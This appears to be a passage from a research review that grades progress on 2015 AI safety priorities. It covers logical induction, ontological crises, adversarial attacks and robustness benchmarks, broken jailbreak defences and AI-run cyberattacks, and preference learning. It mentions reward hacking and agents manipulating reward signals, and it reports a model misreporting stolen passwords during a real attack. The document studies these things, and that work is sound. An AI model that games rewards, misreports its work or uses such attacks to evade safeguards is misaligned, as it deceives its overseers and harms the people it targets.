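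Self-modification is rated *small* in both periods and was close to *stalled* in the first. Demski and colleagues knew of no earlier published theorem of this kind for updateless agents. Work on correlated decisions was *small* in 2020–2023 and just qualifies as *active* in 2026. Philosophers and computer scientists unconnected to the drafters publish on it, Carnegie Mellon has a laboratory for the foundations of cooperative AI, and in 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a shared set of test questions for language models. The problem is also less hypothetical now that companies run many copies of the same model at once.

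### Uncertainty about logical facts

Demski and colleagues trace the weaknesses of their theorem to a separate problem on the list, that of reasoning about the consequences of one's own beliefs before working them out. Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about those consequences. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian is never unsure about arithmetic.

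Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this ideal with a market. On day n the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true. Meanwhile a slow process proves theorems, and Dₙ is the set it has proved by day n. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, in time polynomial in n. Write W for any assignment of truth values that Dₙ has not yet ruled out, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the net worth of all the trader's deals so far if W is correct. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

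{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W not ruled out by Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. It risks a limited amount and can make unlimited profits. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

Suppose the market keeps pricing both "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" at 60 cents, for one program after another. A trader who sells a share of each collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1. Repeating this would bring in unlimited profit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop mispricing such pairs, even for programs too slow to run. Similar arguments show that its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents if no quick method predicts the digits, and that it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

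Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, but called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for prices at which they can gain almost nothing in total. It can't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so the prices on any particular day may be nonsense. This is a particular problem for an updateless agent, which would have to act on its earliest and worst beliefs.

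Logical uncertainty is *small* in both periods. Logical induction is probably the best theorem from this part of the list, and mathematicians and philosophers still work on related questions. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), for example, concerns the limits of computable inductive logics. But the subject has no common test for comparing groups' results and no users outside research.

### Agents inside the world they model

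The standard mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it. It is also uncomputable, so the environments it considers cannot include AIXI itself. A real machine is part of the world, and other things in that world can damage, copy or predict it. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the right ideal would be for such an agent, and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) collected the open problems.

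The main technical tool is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in paradoxical cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related device for a predictor that belongs to the world it predicts. The predictor's output depends on the device's answers, and those answers must correctly describe that output. The paper proves that a predictor and device can meet both conditions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues this work. Embedded agency is *small* in both periods.

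The drafters also listed bounded rationality, which Russell had worked on since the 1990s. The aim is to find the best program for a given computer, taking into account the computation needed to reach a decision, rather than the best decision in the abstract. This item goes from *small* to *changed*. Developers have taken up the question using very little of the theory. They now train language models to reason at varying length before answering, and measure how much each extra unit of computation improves accuracy.

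### When the goal refers to nothing

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* illustrates an ontological crisis with an AI that sets out to fill heaven with souls and then learns that souls don't exist. It suggests that "the meaningfulness of human life" might turn out to be undefined in the same way. It also notes that people have been through such crises, since almost nobody values the will of Zeus any more.

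de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already tried to work out a solution. Peter de Blanc was at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. The goal is now undefined until someone translates it. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same in any model. But de Blanc rejected this option, because people care about the world, and an agent that cares about readings has a reason to tamper with its sensors.

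His method applies to models with a finite list of states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives what the sensors show in each state. The agent has an old model, with subscript 0, and a utility U for each old state. It wants utilities for the states of a new model, with subscript 1. De Blanc looked for a map φ that describes every new state as a mixture of old ones. A new state s then gets the average

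U₁(s) = Σⱼ φ(j | s) · U(j),

where φ(j | s) is the share of old state j in the mixture.

To choose φ, he added a map ψ in the other direction and required each model to be able to stand in for the other. Translate a new state into old terms, take an action in the old model, and translate the result back. The outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. The sensor readings should match too. He measured each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and looked for the maps that minimize

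Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. This map was the best result from ten runs of a simple search, each with a random starting point. The last row applies the same map to a different goal.

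| New place | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

With one goal, the agent goes to the right end, as expected. With the other goal, the method makes the middle of the corridor about half as good as place 4, although nothing about the corridor or the original goal implies that value.

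De Blanc's method cannot detect that a goal has become void, because φ must describe every new state as some mixture of old ones. In the souls example, suppose that in the old model churchgoers' souls reach heaven and nobody else's do. The new model has churchgoers and other people, but no souls. The best map pairs churchgoers with churchgoers, so the translated goal values church attendance for its own sake, and the agent keeps filling churches even though there are no souls to save. The programmers might still have wanted church attendance, or they might have wanted people to be kind, but neither model contains that information. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and intractable for large models, and said he hoped to open the subject rather than close it.

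Soares restated the problem as *ontology identification* in his 2014 report and, with Fallenstein, in the agenda. The problem is how to take a goal stated in one set of concepts and find those concepts in a model of the world. Their example is a goal of making diamond, defined by its atomic structure. De Blanc used two small tables that a person could read, whereas Soares and Fallenstein assumed that the agent's model might be any program that predicts its observations, with nothing in it labelled "carbon". If the program simulates quantum physics, it may contain nothing that exactly matches an atom.

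### Whether later work continues the problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published at the Alignment Research Center in December 2021, clearly does. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph in front of the lens, the predicted picture looks fine, although the AI's model may include the theft. The developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state, but they can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a reporter that accurately translates the AI's model gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. Training therefore can't distinguish the two reporters, which give different answers when a thief is clever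 enough to fool the person watching.

This is a version of ontology identification in which people don't have to write down a utility function but still need a translation between two pictures of the world. The center paid out $274,000 in prizes for proposals in 2022, but found none that worked in the worst case. Others have since looked for signs of truth and falsehood inside language models, which is a branch of interpretability. They mostly test on statements that people can check, which leaves out the hard case where people can't.

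John Wentworth, an independent researcher, hoped the translation might be easy. His *natural abstraction* hypothesis is that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, because the world has only a few good summaries. In 2025 he and David Lorell proved a theorem about when this must happen. Once you know the temperature of a container of gas, one part of it, X₁, gives no more information about a distant part, X₂. You can also work out the temperature from either part alone. Suppose one agent's model contains a quantity Λ with the first property, and another agent's contains Λ′ with the second. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the values of Λ′ worked out from each part are independent too. But those values are equal, and independent quantities can be equal only if they are constant. Λ therefore determines Λ′, which means the second agent's concept can be translated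 into the first agent's terms.

That is the most direct continuation of de Blanc's work, and it deals well with a case close to his temperature example. It also shows which goals are safe, because a concept with both properties survives a change of model as long as the two models predict the same observations. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for souls, or for anything else unnecessary to the better model.

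Some empirical evidence supports convergence. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that vision networks and language models represent the same things in increasingly similar ways as they improve. But the similarity reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they acknowledged they could not tell whether this was high.

Studies of how learned concepts generalise are less closely related to ontological crises. The drafters asked for them in a separate passage on validity, and remarked that little such work existed. In a well-known example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent had learned the wrong goal from the start, and the new levels exposed this. The case looks like de Blanc's corridor, but the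 agent's picture of the world had not changed, so a theory of ontological crises would not have helped.

Concept generalisation is rated *active* in both periods because many independent groups work on it, they share benchmarks, and developers need the results. One such benchmark is WILDS, a 2021 collection that includes photographs from unfamiliar hospitals and places. Ontological crises are rated *small* in both periods. Rating them *changed* would give the 2021 report credit for a field in which researchers mostly study easier questions.

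Researchers have neglected ontological crises largely because of how people build AI. A crisis in the 2015 sense requires a goal defined in terms of a particular model of the world, and a language model has no such goal. Developers give it instructions in ordinary words and rely on it to interpret them sensibly. This removes the original puzzle for present systems, but only as long as the machine's understanding of words like "harm" stays close to ours. The example of the diamond in the vault illustrates what could happen if it doesn't.

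### MIRI's change of course

In December 2020 MIRI announced that a separate, mostly unpublished research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. He argued that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time without an international effort to stop frontier AI development. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team later that year.

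Some of its former researchers continued this work. In *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski wrote that he was not being funded for his work on self-trust and invited donations. He argues that the work matters because a safety property is of little use if the system will later choose to remove it. Demski and colleagues accept that their theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer practical advice, but they expect to make them more realistic step by step. *Abram Demski*, his page at MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, describes a project to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to work out when the first should trust the second. Theorists also met at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon in March 2025, and at ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, in Berkeley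 in 2024 and 2025.

Hibbard's objection has held up well. No company is known to train or check a model with any of these theorems, and the AI systems that now write code for their successors learned to do so from data. But MIRI's argument was mainly about time. If governments halted frontier development, as MIRI wants, this slow theoretical work would become much more worthwhile than it is now.

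## Experiments on attacks against and by learned systems

Security research proceeds mostly by attack, where one group publishes a defence, another tries to break it, and the outcome is a number that others can check. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* dealt mainly with ordinary software in its security paragraphs. It called for removing flaws like the one behind the Heartbleed bug, and suggested using machine learning to detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable errors in code. It also anticipated that attackers would use AI. It did not mention adversarial examples, which have since become the subject of a large field.

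### Small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r that label. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they used a standard approximate method. This method worked on every picture they tried and every network they studied. Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks the same year.

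The size of a change matters much less than its direction. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Changes computed for one network also caused errors in others, between 2% and 87% of the time depending on the pair, and some worked on networks trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker can therefore practise on their own network before attacking somebody else's.

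The effect puzzled researchers at first, and some blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was nearly the opposite, and that a purely linear classifier already has the problem. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "bus" if the total score is positive. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, and some are positive and some negative. An attacker may shift each input by at most 0.01, so he raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each shift then pushes the score the same way, and the score rises by

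0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0.

A picture that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, and the classifier labels it a bus. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03, if every weight is 0.1 in size. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has far more than 1,000.

This explanation led to an attack on deep networks that takes very little computation. Training already involves calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The attacker makes the same calculation for each input value, then shifts every value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used this single step to make one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of its pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

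The linear explanation is only partly right. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, like the two halves of the absolute value function, and the explanation assumes that a small change stays on one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more than a line in a random direction did. The linear case explains why many tiny changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't accurately describe a deep network. Theorists are still working on an accurate description, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

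### Training against an attacker

One remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly perturbed images hardly helped. A network that resists one attack may still fail against a stronger one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore defined the goal without reference to any particular attack. Let θ be the network's weights, x a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, and L the error. Training should find

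min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ may change each input by at most ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging change the rules allow. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, to choose weights for which even that change does little harm.

In the linear example, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change always moves the score 1.0 toward the wrong side, so a picture is safe only if its score is on the correct side by more than 1.0. Training can achieve this by raising the scores of correct answers or by reducing the total size of the weights. The trained model will tend to rely less on inputs that each provide a little evidence, because an attacker can change them all at once. Those inputs were still useful for ordinary pictures, which is probably one reason robust networks are less accurate.

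Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst change by taking many small steps that raise the error. After each step, they moved any input that had gone beyond ε back to the limit. They repeated this from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures, and the final errors for each picture were nearly the same. This suggests, but does not prove, that the search usually gets close to the worst case. Adversarial training therefore gives weaker assurance than a certificate such as randomized smoothing, though it works against larger changes.

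Mądry and colleagues' main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The trained network still labelled 46% of the pictures correctly under attack. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

### Defences that failed and a common test

Many other groups proposed defences that needed less computation or seemed stronger. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that all nine would withstand an attacker who knows the network and all its weights. Seven relied on hiding the information that attacks use to choose how to change a picture. For example, some defences pass each picture through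 a filter before it reaches the network. If the filter's output doesn't change smoothly with tiny changes to the picture, the attacker can't calculate which changes to make, and the defence looks strong.

But the filtered picture closely resembles the original, so the attacker can run the filter as usual and leave it out when calculating the direction. With this and similar methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving them with between 0% and 9% of their accuracy, and broke the seventh partly. They published in February, before the conference met. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on hiding, still got 47% right.

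Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak. The simplest check is to let the attacker change the picture without limit. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture altogether. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and its failure is not evidence that the defence works. Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they need evidence that no attack works, whereas a single working attack refutes the defence.

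*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made stronger testing routine by setting up a public leaderboard. Every entry is tested with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks (*Auto-ART*, 2026) with no settings for a defence's developer to get wrong. One of them, Square Attack, only tries random changes and observes the outputs, so a defence can't stop it by hiding which direction of change would fool the model. When AutoAttack's developers applied it to more than 50 published defences, almost all scored lower than their papers had claimed. The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, because developers could otherwise build defences that withstand only AutoAttack.

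These results are from RobustBench as of April 2026. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a network labels correctly even under the strongest known attack.

| Network | Pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best entry from 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best entry from 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
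| Best entry overall, from 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Best entry overall, from 2023 | CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The 2017 result has held up well, losing only two points after years of stronger attacks. Later researchers kept adversarial training and improved it with larger networks and more data. The best entry used 300 million synthetic pictures. Progress has slowed, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network as first. An attacker can make that network mislabel about 20% of the pictures, in addition to the 6% it gets wrong without an attack. The task has ten classes and uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

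The table also understates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust. Its best robust network is only about one point less accurate on ordinary pictures than the undefended one, but that undefended network is far from the best available. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks with the best ordinary ones, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The leading robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary networks. This comparison overstates the loss due to robustness itself, because the ordinary networks also differ in design. Where Bunzel could match the design exactly, robust networks were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the test, a loss few companies would accept for protection against an attack they may never face.

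Some researchers doubt that the test measures a realistic threat. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the allowed changes are so large that even simple detectors notice nearly all of them. But an attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it too, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already got past ten detectors that way in 2017. A more serious objection is that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. The benchmark is better understood as a minimum requirement, since a network that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom.

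### Language models

Tests of language models have repeated much of this history. An attack here means getting a model to break its developer's rules or follow instructions an outsider has placed in its input. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had overcome twelve recently published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. *Auto-ART* also cites work that found systematic weaknesses in agents that handle both images and text.

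The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had examined, but that the best-protected ones took its experts far longer than earlier ones had. The extra time helps a developer who can also watch for attacks and close accounts, but those defences aren't available for a picture classifier in a car.

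Robustness is also harder to define for language. For pictures, researchers can agree on a limit, such as changing each pixel by no more than 8 brightness steps. No comparable rule separates a harmless rewording of a request from a manipulative one, so the inner maximum in adversarial training has no exact equivalent for language models. The same specification problem limits proofs about these models.

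### Machines that find and fix flaws

The 2015 suggestion to find flaws through code analysis has worked very well. In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $150 per task, much less than a specialist would charge.

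The teams combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something crashes. This suits language models because a crash is easy to confirm, so a model can guess wrong a hundred times about where a flaw lies and still find it with one guess that crashes the program. Patches are harder to judge because a patch may stop the crash but break something else, and tests catch this only if somebody wrote a test for it.

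Security companies were selling intrusion detection and malware analysis products with learned classifiers well before 2020. Researchers also share datasets such as EMBER, released in 2018, which describes about a million Windows programs. These classifiers have become targets themselves, since malware authors have a strong motive to alter a program until the classifier labels it safe. Mądry and colleagues named malware detection among the security-critical uses that made adversarial examples worrying.

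### Attacks run by AI

The best public measurements of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. An attack on a range takes many linked steps, such as breaking into one machine, stealing a password there and using it to reach the next. This is harder than exploiting a single flaw because one failure can stop the whole attack. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows what a model might do to a poorly defended organisation.

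The institute also measures how long a skilled person would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete. In late 2025 it estimated that this time doubled about every eight months. By May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had lowered the estimate to under five months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend. The exact figure is less reliable than the direction, because long tasks are scarce and a trend estimated from so few models can change quickly.

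Real attacks have followed. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product, and it released too few technical details for outsiders to check the percentage easily. The case still fits the expectation in the 2015 research priorities that cyberattacks between states and private actors would become a risk from near-future AI.

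### Does the contest favour defenders?

The drafters were unsure whether AI would make security easier or harder in the long run, though they added that "from a cryptographic perspective" the conflict seemed to favour defenders. They gave no argument, but the reasoning is familiar from encryption, where adding one bit to a secret key adds almost no work for the user and doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key.

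Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work needed to guess it, but no known change to a learned model gives its defenders a comparable advantage. After more than a decade of work, the best defence for tiny images still fails on a fifth of them. Training a model to resist attacks also takes a lot of computation and lowers its accuracy.

It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in ordinary software. A defender can run the same flaw-finding system as an attacker before releasing the program. Once the defender has removed a flaw from every copy, no attacker can use it. Proofs can rule out whole classes of flaw, and language models have made proofs much easier to write. These advantages favour a company that maintains its own software and updates it quickly. They help much less with a hospital's old equipment or a router whose manufacturer has gone out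 of business. The attacker only needs to find a flaw, whereas the defender must also write a patch, test it and get everybody to install it. Even in DARPA's final, where the machines wrote patches automatically, they left 11 of the 54 planted flaws they found unpatched.

The drafters' guess that defenders would have the advantage is wrong so far for learned models and unproven for ordinary software. It may well come true for software whose owners can afford continuous checking and proof, but only after a dangerous period in which attackers search old code that nobody is repairing. The drafters offered the guess as a reason to pursue defence research "wholeheartedly", but better defences are needed at least as much if attackers have the advantage.

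### Grades

| Topic | 2020–2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (not named on the list) | *active* | *active* |
| Removing exploitable flaws from software and hardware | *active* | *active* |
| Finding flaws through code analysis | *active* | *active* |
| Intrusion detection and malware analysis | *active* | *active* |
| Preventing AI-run cyberattacks | *small* | *active* |
| Trust and reputation between networked systems | *small* | *small* |

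Adversarial robustness easily meets the criteria for an active field. Many groups without ties to the drafters work on it, they share a benchmark, and DARPA funded it by name through its GARD programme. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still treats AutoAttack as the standard tool. The evidence of practical use is weaker for image models than for language models, whose developers routinely hire people to attack them before release.

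The grade for removing exploitable flaws is based partly on the verification work that DARPA and ARIA have funded, and partly on new hardware. In 2022 the chip designer Arm, with British government support, released test boards for CHERI, a processor design that blocks many common memory errors. Preventing AI-run attacks gets a higher grade, *active*, because governments and developers now measure the danger and limit access to models based on the results. Trust between networked systems gets the lowest grade. Researchers still publish reputation models, mostly for sensors and vehicles, but they seem to have no widely used test. Companies now connect large numbers of AI agents to one another, so the drafters may have raised the question of trust too early.

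## Experiments on learning what people want

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* pointed out that nobody could write a utility function that captures an entire body of law. A literal version would work badly anyway, because lawmakers assume that people will interpret the law flexibly, using background values that a machine may lack. The paper used this example to show why human values are harder to write down than rules for a self-driving car. It also predicted that reinforcement learning with a fixed reward would run into something like Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and warned that capable agents would try to "manipulate or directly control their reward signals".

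Their alternative was a system that learns values from people while it runs, either from what people do (inverse reinforcement learning) or from the choices they make when asked (preference learning).

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it the best choice. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem formally and gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The technique is useful when people can do a task more easily than they can score it. In 2023, for example, researchers at Google used it to learn drivers' route preferences from their past trips.

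The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman who owns a car takes the train to work every day. A reward of 2 for the train and 1 for the car explains this, but so does 20 and 10. A reward of 0 for both also fits, because someone who is indifferent might take either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a more troublesome case, in which the same behaviour has two really different explanations. The woman may love trains, or she may hate paying for parking. If a robot wrongly concludes that she loves trains, it will keep buying her train tickets after parking becomes free.

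Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that if people choose with a known kind of randomness, their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward they are seeking, up to a constant.

To infer what people want from what they do, a learner needs a model of how people turn their wants into actions. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so people often make small mistakes and rarely make large ones. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Many would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Most algorithms model people as discounting the future at a constant rate, which rules out this pattern. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied whether a nearly correct model of human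 behaviour is enough to infer a nearly correct reward. They had concluded in earlier work that even mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that the problem remains even if the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They described a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns rewards into behaviour, including any mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour π = p(R) and must infer both p and R from it. For example, a chess player who loses her queen may want to win and have made a careless mistake. She may also be perfectly rational and want only to make exactly the moves she makes. Or she may want to lose, but choose moves so poorly suited to losing that she usually plays well. All three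 explanations predict the same moves in every future game, so watching more games won't show which is correct.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every explanation has to include a description of her behaviour, and "She wants exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to that. "She wants to lose" is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, one for the reward and one for the planner, so the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally and without a proof, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the shortest one, because it has to describe human error in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will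 pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They concluded that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it cannot get from observation alone. One such assumption is that the chess player is usually right when she says the queen was a blunder. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who has made a mistake. Value learning therefore remains possible, but a machine could not discover human values just by watching people for long enough.

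### Learning as a cooperative game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues objected that standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. An expert who just makes coffee efficiently teaches a robot less than one who also shows it where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate. They also argued that the robot shouldn't adopt the reward it infers as its own, because its owner doesn't want it to desire coffee for itself.

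"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game between a person and a robot. The person knows a parameter θ that determines the reward, and the robot doesn't. Both receive the same reward, so the person gains by teaching the robot about θ, and the robot gains by learning it.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

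| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is best for her at that moment, but the robot then infers only that θ is below one half. It acts on the average of those values, 0.25, and makes nothing but staples. If she gives up 0.02 in the first round by not making two staples, she gains 4.1 in the second. People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have a reason not to do what is best for themselves at that moment, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes they do.

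Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward settings. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. Both players were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would teach.

Solving these games is hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described the problem as previously intractable and reduced the computation required by an exponential factor, using two players cooking a meal as its example. Designers must also list the possible rewards in advance and assume something about how people choose actions for a given θ, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too. The model has mostly influenced how researchers think about uncertain machines, for instance in the off-switch game,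 which is used to study when a robot should let a person turn it off.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Nobody can demonstrate how to control a robot with dozens of joints and no human shape, though most people can recognise a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They assumed that a neural network could give each clip a reward r such that

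P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula again assumes noisy rationality, but for choices between clips instead of actions.

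People compared clips throughout the agent's training, so the reward network kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour. To save effort, Christiano and colleagues showed people the pairs of clips for which predictions varied most across several copies of the reward network.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but it failed to beat the first level of Q*bert. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in under an hour from 900 comparisons made by the researchers. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about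 $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for one Atari run.

In one test, a program stood in for the human judges and compared only clips from the beginning of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going endlessly, because the reward network had captured only part of the goal.

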